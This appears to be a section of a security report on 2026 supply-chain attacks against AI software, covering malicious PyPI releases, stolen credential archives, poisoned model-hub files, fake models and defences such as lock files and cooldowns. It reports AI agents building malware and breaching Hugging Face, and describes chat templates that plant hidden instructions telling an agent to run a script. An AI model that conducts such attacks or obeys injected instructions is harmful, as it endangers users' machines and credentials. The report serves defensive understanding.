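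The share seems to have been lower when attackers published LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October. The version was on PyPI for 104 minutes. Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. pepy.tech's *litellm* page records 114 million downloads of the package in the 30 days to early December, or about 2,640 a minute. At that rate, the package would be downloaded about 274,000 times in 104 minutes, and the bad version would account for about 18% of those downloads.

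This comparison is rough because it applies a later month's rate to October and combines counts from different organisations. But it is consistent with the age of the versions people use. Over the past quarter, the second most downloaded version was from the 1.83 series, which LiteLLM began in March. Some users may have pinned their versions after the first attack.

### Why downloads are not victims

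Download counts may include mirrors and automated builds, as PyPI Stats warns, so they can greatly overstate the number of victims.

Download counts can also understate how many machines a bad release reached. A company might have downloaded LiteLLM once while building a container image (a ready-to-run copy of a program and everything it needs), then started that image on a hundred servers.

The malware also had to run. FutureSearch assumes it ran in each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 made with pip, reasoning that pip is a Python program and Python runs start-up hooks. However, pip has already started by the time it writes the hook to disk, so the hook can't run until Python starts again. On a machine that only stores packages, that may never happen.

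### Who escaped, and why

The bad LiteLLM release in March did not affect people who used the official container image or the hosted service, or who installed the code directly from GitHub. LiteLLM says it builds the image with exact versions of its dependencies and does not use the package from PyPI.

The official image gave no such protection in October, when the attackers controlled the pipeline that built it. They published malicious images under the labels v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. Cornelißen reports that these were on both Docker Hub and GitHub's image registry. The images stayed available for almost an hour longer than the package on PyPI, so a company that had switched from pip to the official image after March, a sensible reading of LiteLLM's advice, could have been worse off.

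The publisher can move even the main-stable label to a new image at any time. Users who requested an older image by its hash would have kept getting that image.

Other people escaped because their applications never imported the malicious code. This could protect users of LiteLLM 1.82.7, which made up 31% of the downloads FutureSearch counted, but not users of 1.82.8 or 1.107.0, which had start-up hooks that didn't depend on an import.

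Start-up hooks also make it risky to look for the malware. In March, LiteLLM instructed users to check their version with pip. Since pip runs on Python, this check could have started the malware in 1.82.8. After the October attack, GitGuardian (2026) advised people not to run Python or pip in a suspect environment, but to rebuild it and revoke its credentials from a clean machine.

Uninstalling the package may not be enough either, because the hook can remain outside the package's folder. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version.

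### The compromise of Microsoft's agent-framework

The attack on agent-framework in November 2026 used the same kind of start-up hook against a much smaller package. Microsoft published the clean version 1.26.0 on 12 November. On 17 November, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Read's report for Wiz, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), found that neither was available by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that they were available until roughly 21:20.

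Any project that asked for version 1.26 or later could have received either malicious version.

The attacker gave the malicious files names that suggested routine diagnostics. The malware collected environment variables and cloud tokens, and looked for up to 60 files that might hold credentials, including logins for Microsoft's cloud, settings for pip and npm, and Hugging Face tokens. It also marked its own processes so that the programs it started would not run it again. The LiteLLM 1.82.8 malware had no such check, and the resulting crash led to its discovery.

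Version 1.26.2 was a modified copy of 1.26.1 that sent its data to the same address. The attacker restored the file altered in 1.26.1 and put the malware in files with different names, so a search for the old names would miss it. Version 1.26.2 also searched more places, raised the limit to 80 files and requested identity tokens from GitHub Actions. If a company's Microsoft cloud account trusts a GitHub workflow, an attacker can exchange such a token for access to the account without stealing a stored password.

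Aikido considers build machines the most exposed, because many of them install everything from scratch for each job and give the job access to other systems. It estimates that the package is downloaded about 190,000 times a month and warns that even 45 minutes of exposure is significant.

The number of malicious downloads was probably fairly small, though. Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week is about four a minute, or 180 to 220 in the 45 to 55 minutes that the malware was available. If 46% of these took the newest version, as estimated for LiteLLM in March, about 85 to 100 were malicious. The true number could be higher, since the attack happened during the working day in the United States.

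The attacker also chose a poor place to send the data. Both versions used webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. Its free tier accepts at most 100 requests per address, and the malware did not retry failed requests. Read confirmed that the attacker was using the free tier and that the address captured no more than 50 requests.

The malware ran each time Python started, so one machine could have sent several of the 50 requests, and there may have been fewer than 50 victims. But a single request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account, build system and package registries, so even a few could be very damaging.

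**What is known about the cause.** Microsoft had not explained how the attack happened by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The available evidence points to a direct upload to PyPI:

- Microsoft's public repository had no release called 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malware.
- Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source archive together, but 1.26.1 had only a wheel.
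- Microsoft normally releases agent-framework-core, which does most of the work, under the same version number. The malicious 1.26.1 still required version 1.26.0 of it.

LiteLLM's October release showed that a clean repository does not rule out an attack on the release pipeline. The missing source archive and the mismatched version are better evidence, because Microsoft's usual process would probably have produced both correctly. A stolen token or account therefore seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

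In an earlier attack, in May, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reports that they had real publishing credentials and bypassed Microsoft's pipeline, and that Microsoft confirmed the compromise. Read says the attackers had stolen a PyPI token, but has found no link between the two attacks.

### Confirmed losses

The best-documented victim of the LiteLLM malware is Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Mercor said it was affected by the malicious March versions and had contained unauthorised activity (The Hacker News, 2026).

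According to the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. This is weaker evidence than Mercor's own statement, because a customer may have several reasons for leaving. By July, Mercor was nevertheless in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion.

Two other confirmed losses came from the earlier attack on the Trivy scanner and did not depend on LiteLLM. Checkmarx said that credentials stolen through Trivy let attackers into its GitHub repositories and helped them publish malicious files. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

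### The stolen archive

In August, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock published analyses of data the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK listed more than 2,500 organisations.

The dates in the data contradict GitGuardian, which attributes all of this to the short time that the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected data from 2,085 of them, or 95%, before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built their malicious version of Trivy.

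That leaves 103 organisations that first appear on 24 March. Some of these may also have been hit through Trivy, and some that appeared earlier may have been hit again through LiteLLM, so 103 is only a rough estimate of LiteLLM's share. It is still far below the 2,500 that headlines have linked to the package.

The organisations listed are not all confirmed victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that a "high confidence" rating describes whose systems a file came from, not whether anyone used the credentials. SOCRadar's records for Volkswagen, for example, cover 2,242 pipeline runs but contain no secrets. Another record has 3,459 secrets from six files, which could mean a few machines repeatedly printed the same kinds of settings.

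Even the owner of a file can be hard to identify. GitGuardian describes a record that contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from the systems of its subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock found live passwords and keys in files with no company email address, domain or machine name. Nobody can warn the owners of those files, who will not appear on any list of victims.

Many owners had months to replace their stolen credentials. But TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some in August and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. The FBI had warned in July that criminals were likely to use credentials from the campaign long after the theft. SOCRadar found a broker offering more than 150 GB of the data on Telegram.

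Hudson Rock suggests that the stolen data explains some recent ransomware attacks, based on what the attackers probably had before they began extorting victims. That makes the link plausible, but a victim may have lost the same credentials in other ways.

### What thieves gain from an AI gateway

Servers like LiteLLM's proxy are called AI gateways. The proxy passes on requests and lets a company give each team its own key and budget. This is normally safer than copying the providers' keys into every program, but it puts all those keys in one database, which the October malware read.

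A thief with a provider's key can bypass the gateway and its budgets and logs, so the company may notice only when it checks the provider's records or receives the bill. Running AI models on stolen accounts is called LLMjacking.

Cloud credentials can serve the same purpose, because cloud companies also sell access to AI models. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys for 157 of the organisations in the stolen archive and Amazon cloud keys for 321. Counting only keys issued by AI companies would therefore understate how many organisations were at risk of this kind of theft.

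An attacker who has only the provider's key may not be able to read a company's past conversations, depending on what the provider stores and makes available. Control of the gateway is more dangerous because users' messages and the models' answers pass through it. The back door in LiteLLM 1.107.0 could have let attackers read them, but it is unknown whether they did.

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of uploading the October version, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could access. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach connected with that release.

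## Model hubs as a second route into applications

A lock file for the summarising program fixes the version of every package, but not of the model the program fetches from the Hugging Face Hub. The model comes from a repository, a folder that can hold weights (the numbers the model learned in training), settings, a conversation template and Python code. pip doesn't download these files, so the protections built around PyPI don't apply.

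Downloading these files only copies them to the machine. The danger comes when a program loads or uses them.

### Pickle files and repository code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way to save an object, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Most of these instructions create numbers, text and lists, but an instruction can also name a function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while loading the file. An attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the machine before the program uses the model, and there is no bug to fix because pickle is designed to call functions this way.

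PyTorch saves models with pickle, often in files ending in .pth. These files are unrelated to the start-up hooks with the same ending. Rapid7, a security company, found .pth model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the machine.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files with `weights_only` on by default, which limits what it loads to arrays of numbers and other simple values. Programs that switch it off, or that use an older PyTorch without switching it on, are still exposed to malicious model files.

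A model's weights can't be used without code that defines how to combine them. The transformers package includes this code for well-known kinds of model. For a new kind, the model's author can put Python files in its repository, with a settings file that specifies which ones transformers should use. The package runs these files only if the developer sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The author's code then has all the application's permissions, like the code of an imported package. PyTorch Hub, which loads models directly from GitHub, has a similar option called `trust_repo`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of code that runs in this way.

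In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in transformers that let a model run any code during an ordinary load, even with `trust_remote_code` off. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker only had to put malicious content in the model's settings file. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. A developer who had pinned one of these versions as a precaution would have kept the flaw until they changed the pin.

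### What safetensors removes and leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that people could share weights without pickle. A safetensors file begins with a list of the arrays it contains, giving the name, type, shape and position of each. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format cannot specify a function for the loader to call, so to run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader.

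Safetensors protects only the weights file. The repository can still contain Python code, settings and a conversation template, and a user may still follow instructions to run a script. The format also doesn't check how the model behaves. Someone could train a model to give harmful answers to certain questions and publish it in a file that is safe to load.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that store a whole model from those that store only part of it. If a file holds only weights, the user has to import, download or copy the model's code from somewhere else. The table draws on the paper's comparison and adds safetensors.

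| Format or setting | What the file holds | Can it run its author's code? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with `weights_only` off | Weights or a whole model | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch with `weights_only` on | Weights | Not by design, but the model's code must come from elsewhere |
| safetensors | Weights | Not by design, but the model's code must come from elsewhere |
| Keras with safe mode off | A whole model | Yes, by design |
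| Keras with safe mode on | A whole model | Keras tries to prevent it |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A whole model | Yes, by design |
| ONNX | A whole model | Not by design, because it allows only a fixed set of operations |

Researchers examined the five most widely used machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs. They then tested tools advertised as loading a whole model safely and found six previously unreported flaws, each of which let a malicious model run any code. Some were in the safe mode of Keras, a library for building neural networks. That mode had no officially recorded flaws before then.

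Several of these tools store models as JSON, a plain-text data format. A JSON file can contain the name of a function, and if the loader looks up that name and calls the function, the file can do much the same harm as a pickle, although people often assume JSON is safe. Developers can fix the individual flaws, but any loader that rebuilds complicated objects from a file from an untrusted source may have more.

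Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that they tended to trust settings with reassuring names. That trust could make a partly effective setting dangerous, because someone who relies on "safe mode" may load a model they would otherwise have avoided.

Settings files also allow other attacks. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identifies three kinds, which abuse operations on files, websites and repositories. The paper's detection tool reads each settings file together with the code that uses it, because the same setting can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another.

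### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long piece of text. A chat template is a small program that assembles this text, marking which parts are instructions from the application and which come from the user. The template usually comes with the model and runs on every request. Its author can therefore add instructions that the user never sees.

This matters most for GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Pillar Security says GGUF is popular because it suits compressed models, which can be 50–75% smaller than the originals, and because one file holds everything needed to run them. That file includes the chat template, which few users have reason to open.

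On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Malspark examined 572,184 chat templates and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) counts 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

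Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part that software for running models doesn't read. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, would extract the hidden program and run it. The program stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency.

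The other three were identical copies of a small model from an account called timdedid. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. This would achieve nothing in a simple chat window, but it could work if the model controlled an AI agent with permission to run commands. The user would then not have to paste anything.

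Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the real number is probably much lower. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the command that started it. People who downloaded later copies still had to paste the command. The remaining 482 downloads were dangerous only to people who connected the model to a suitable agent. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but Faisal reports that a copy was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models.

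The rate of one in 45,000 is reassuring about this technique, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of the hub as a whole. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden attachments in GGUF files, while other attackers use pickle files or Python code.

Attackers can also use templates to target the software that runs them. Templates are written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, and an attacker can try to write one that escapes Jinja and runs ordinary Python. The transformers library runs templates in a sandbox that blocks this, but some model servers don't use one.

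### Fake models in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the most popular new repository on Hugging Face was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. Their only change was to tell users to download the repository and run a script.

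The script printed fake training results to look like a normal loader. On Windows it also downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. Users ran the script themselves, so the attack did not rely on pickle or `trust_remote_code`, and a safer file format would not have stopped it.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. But the false figures put the repository at the top of the list where people look for new models.

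HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, uploaded two weeks earlier under another account. The repositories used the names of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The script fetched its instructions from a public website each time it ran, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository, even for users who had saved one fixed version.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the Chinese language model Qwen2. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. It relied on code in the repositories, and if the server allowed `trust_remote_code`, the malware ran before any weights had loaded.

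The most popular of these repositories contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as part of Linux and removed any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the repository because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and its code was ordinary Python.

By 28 October this repository had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns against treating each download as an infected server. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests a fairly modest operation, though a miner earns little if someone notices it quickly. In one case nine machines, apparently from the same cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later.

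Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but the campaign continued, and 19 new repositories appeared within days.

One repository published on 24 November used all three methods of running code: malicious Python files, two malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to escape from its sandbox. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by JFrog, which concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Recent versions of PyTorch and transformers would have blocked the pickles and the template by default. The Python files needed `trust_remote_code` to run.

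The malware collected passwords and keys and uploaded them to a repository on Hugging Face. These uploads could look like normal use of the hub to a company's network administrators. Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested it on its own machine, which published the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

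In March, researchers had found another fake Qwen2, this time a pickle file of only 10.2 KB that gave an attacker remote control. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 108 downloads in three days. A real language model takes up hundreds of megabytes or more, so the size alone was suspicious. Every scanner on the hub had either passed the file or not yet checked it.

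The same case seems to be among four malware samples reported in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). That study proposes running a model in isolation and watching what it does, which removes the need to recognise every way of hiding malicious code. This method can still miss malware that activates only for a particular user or on a particular date.

Some criminals use the hub simply as free storage. In *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, Satou (2026) describes a malicious npm package that fetched its malware from Hugging Face and sent stolen data to private datasets there. People who installed the package may never have used a model. In *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in December that thousands of these pages led players to a credential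 stealer.

### How far flagged models spread

A risky model that people already use can spread through other people's work, whereas a fake model first has to attract users. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for models flagged by Protect AI, one of the companies that scan the hub. They also searched the code of Spaces, the applications that people host on Hugging Face, and followed the labels that record which model another was built from.

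| Where flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Places in the code that name one | More than 21,000 |
| Software packages | 185 |
| Models built from a flagged model | 419 |
| Spaces | More than 1,200 |

One sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had built 24 other models from it. Five of the repositories shipped it inside container images meant for production.

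These figures measure exposure, not infection. A scanner may have flagged a file only because it contained something that could run code, and a classifier with hundreds of thousands of users is unlikely to be plain malware. The search also counted any mention of a name, even in projects that nobody runs. But it covered only public code, so it missed companies that use these models privately.

A new model doesn't inherit a malicious pickle from the original if its author saves the weights in safetensors. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models derived from the classifier had kept the unsafe format. The author's own machine is at risk in either case, because the author has to load the original model to build on it.

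The study also shows that public warnings have a limited effect. Protect AI's results appear on the hub, yet thousands of projects still refer to flagged models. Many developers probably never see the warning, because their programs fetch the model by name without anyone opening its page.

### When the hub opens the files itself

A model hub also has to process strangers' files, for example to display a dataset or convert a model. This can put the hub's own systems at risk.

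In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could compromise a Hugging Face service that converted pickle models to safetensors, a format meant to remove the danger of pickle. The service had to load each pickle to convert it, so a malicious file could run code there and steal the token of the bot that sent converted files to model owners. With that token, the attacker could have proposed altered weights to any public repository in the name of the trusted service.

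A real break-in followed in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that used two weaknesses to run code on a machine that processed datasets. One weakness was in a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in how a template in the dataset's settings was handled. The attacker then stole cloud credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

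The attacker was an AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the attack, but by the end of the month Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, attributed it to OpenAI's models.

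The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. It said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces. This is a weaker claim, but a stronger one would be hard to make about millions of repositories.

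Hugging Face runs the hub and also publishes transformers and some of its dependencies on PyPI. The summarising program therefore relies on the same company for both packages and models, and an intruder with the right credentials might have been able to reach applications through both.

### Names that change hands

A model's full name combines an account name and a model name, as in openai/privacy-filter, and only the account's owner can publish under that account. This protects users better than PyPI does, and a user who knew OpenAI's account name could have spotted that Open-OSS/privacy-filter was a fake. But anyone can register an account name that sounds official. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on this kind of typosquatting, in which malicious repositories pose as popular models.

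A model hub account that uses a company's name can mislead even that company's employees. A case study in Prompt Risk DB describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation on Hugging Face under a company's name. Employees of the company found it, assumed it was official and joined.

Unit 42 showed in 2025 that when a user deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and recreate its models at the same addresses. Programs that loaded a model by name would then fetch the new owner's version. If the original owner had moved the model to another account, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, but the redirect stopped working once someone else had taken the old name.

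Unit 42 found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It registered some of these names, uploaded its own files and ran code in the environments where the services deployed the models. Customers who picked such a model from the catalogue would have had no reason to check who owned the Hugging Face account behind it. Hive Security lists this kind of takeover among five main ways to attack users of model repositories.

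The method resembles buying expired email domains to take over PyPI accounts, but it takes less work because the programs already trust the name and the attacker needs no password reset. Attackers can also claim names in advance. Besides its two malicious models, Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release.

### Hubs and package registries compared

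| | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What a name shows | Which project it is, but not who owns it | Which account published the model |
| Automatic checks | Form and name at upload, with malware reviewed after reports | Scans for malware, dangerous pickle content and leaked secrets |
| Replacing a published file | Impossible under the same filename | Possible at any time, as a new revision |
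| What a user gets by default | The newest version that fits | The newest revision |
| How to fix a version | A lock file with hashes | The identifier of one revision |
| Proof of origin | Attestations for some files | Optional signatures |

Hugging Face does more automatic scanning than PyPI. It checks every upload with an antivirus program, lists suspicious imports in pickle files and shows scan results from Protect AI and JFrog. Other hubs do less. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle, another large hub, documented no malware scanning of users' models and relied mainly on isolating the cloud machines where people ran them. Scanners can miss code that an attacker has disguised or written in an unfamiliar way, so a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

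Hugging Face stores models with Git, which gives every revision an identifier calculated from its contents. A developer who specifies a revision gets exactly those files, even if the owner later changes the model. Anyone who had specified an earlier revision would therefore not have received Mir2k's later templates. Specifying a revision would also protect developers if a stranger reused an abandoned name, because the stranger's altered repository would not contain that revision and the load would fail.

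Most programs request a model by name alone and accept whatever the repository contains. Pinning the model to one revision may not be enough, because a settings file can make the transformers library fetch the Python code from a different repository, which the developer has to pin separately.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal by Meiklejohn and others to give models signatures and records of origin like those of software packages. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, either through Sigstore or with a key the publisher keeps. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue this way.

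Signing the full list matters because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, point out that publishers often sign or hash weights but leave templates and settings unprotected. They tested 15 language and image models and changed what users saw by altering only a settings file and the script that handled the model's answers, so a signature on the weights would have remained valid.

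Signing every file would not have stopped most of the incidents of 2026, because the attackers owned the accounts and could have signed their own models. A signature helps when the user knows whose it should be. For instance, a program that accepts Privacy Filter only with OpenAI's signature would reject both a look-alike and a model uploaded by a stranger who had taken over an abandoned name. But developers have to write that check into the program, and they rarely seem to do so.

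## What each defence stops, and what it costs

An attack on a package succeeds only if the attacker publishes a malicious version, an installer selects it, its code runs and finds a secret, and the secret still works when the attacker tries it. Each defence interrupts one of these steps. Most also delay updates or take somebody's time.

### Lock files

A lock file limits the installer to files that match the recorded hashes. This works because even a tiny change to a file changes its hash completely. With SHA-256, the usual method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

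If an attacker changes one line in a package, pip's hash check fails and pip stops before unpacking anything. To pass the check, the attacker would need a malicious file with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one.

The check doesn't help if the lock file records the bad version. A lock file updated at noon UTC on 24 March 2026 could have recorded LiteLLM 1.82.8, and every machine that used that file would then have installed the malware.

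A project with a lock file is therefore exposed mainly when somebody updates it. The malicious March versions of LiteLLM were available for about 2.5 hours. If a project updates once a month at a random time, the chance that it does so during those hours is

2.5 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.35%

A build machine that installs the newest version several times an hour would almost certainly have installed the malicious LiteLLM release. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* reports that lock files kept that release out of the company's software for testing and monitoring AI agents.

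uv, pipenv and pip-compile can all make lock files, and pip has an experimental command for it. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` does not make a real lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

Short scripts often have no lock file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the instructions and scripts that people share for AI agents, describes an attack that SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. A Python script can list the packages it needs, and uv installs them when the script runs. An attacker can publish a harmless script that accepts any version of some package, wait until reviewers have approved it, and then add malware to the package. Reviewers can't find the malware because it doesn't exist yet when they check the script. Specifying exact package versions would prevent this and take the script's author almost no effort.

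### Cooldowns

A cooldown is an installer setting that ignores releases younger than a chosen age. With a three-day cooldown, someone installing LiteLLM at noon on 24 March could have got only versions uploaded before noon on 21 March. The malicious versions were gone long before they would have been old enough to install.

| Malicious package | Time available on PyPI | Gone within three days? |
|---|---|---|
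| agent-framework, November 2026 | About 45 to 55 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| mistralai, May 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | No |
| gptplus, 2023–2024 | About a year | No |
| The package that stole Amazon cloud credentials, 2021–2024 | More than three and a half years | No |

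Cooldowns work best against hijacked packages, which have many users who may notice a problem, and are less reliable against obscure fakes. About 90% of the malicious packages that PyPI dealt with in May 2026 were gone within 66 hours, so a three-day wait would have outlasted slightly more than that.

The software engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, calling them "empirically effective" and free in most cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys the tools that offer them. Larson requested the survey and wanted every tool to offer cooldowns, so that people would have time to respond to automated attacks.

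uv has accepted a wait such as "3 days" since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025, and lets users set a different limit for a particular package, according to Willison. The setting is called `exclude-newer`. pip's equivalent, `uploaded-prior-to`, arrived in version 26.0 in January 2026 but at first accepted only a fixed date, which users had to keep moving forward. Version 26.1 added waits counted in days. In version 26.2, PyPA extended the setting to installations from pylock.toml, a standard lock file format, and to pip's list of outdated packages. PyPI recommends putting the cooldown in the machine's global settings so that it applies to every installation.

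Recommended waits before adopting a new release vary. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates, now waits three days by default because this gets users "past the window where most of these attacks live", as quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. It can also apply different waits to major releases and small fixes, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks with uv* suggests seven days for most projects and 30 for production systems.

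Cooldowns can block a version that a project needs. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, adopted a four-day wait on 27 March 2026, three days after the LiteLLM attack. *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026) also had to change Airflow's requirements to accept an older version of one dependency, because the version it needed was too new. Developers may find such conflicts hard to diagnose, since uv's error message doesn't show that the cooldown excluded a version.

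A cooldown also gives little protection against ordinary bugs, because developers usually fix a buggy release without withdrawing it. LiteLLM reports that versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 doubled or tripled some customers' daily AI spending from 4 July 2026 until a fix came out on 10 July. Someone with a seven-day cooldown could have installed the faulty version a week late and then waited another week for the fix.

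### Objections to waiting

Cooldowns depend on somebody finding the malware during the wait. If it is found only when users install it, those who wait are protected because others installed it first. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports Cal Paterson's argument that cooldowns may work for individuals but that a whole community could not rely on them "as a sensible or moral system". Community-wide use would require every installer to offer the setting and every project to use it.

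One reply is that researchers scan new uploads without waiting for a victim. The attacks of March 2026 only partly support this. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx, but FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because the malware crashed an engineer's machine. If everyone had waited three days, researchers would have had far longer to find it, but we can't know whether they would have succeeded.

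Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry accepts a new release but distributes it only after a delay. This would protect everyone without users having to configure anything, and researchers could examine the files before users received them. The registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, whereas with cooldowns each user decides.

Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes. As Jensen and colleagues argued when they announced LiteLLM's private registry, attackers can study a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* cites the PHP2Shell incident of October 2026, in which attackers exploited a flaw within hours of its fix. A three-day wait could leave a server exposed while such attacks are under way.

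But for many projects, three more days would make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, the main registry for Java. When a fix came out before the flaw became public, projects usually updated on their normal schedule and so did not use the head start. Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update.

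Developers who need to react quickly can bypass the cooldown. Dependabot and a similar service, Renovate, ignore it for security updates by default, and pip and uv users can override it by hand. In either case, the cooldown no longer protects them from that release. In the Ultralytics attack, the replacement for the first bad version was also malicious, so anyone who bypassed the cooldown to get it would have been infected.

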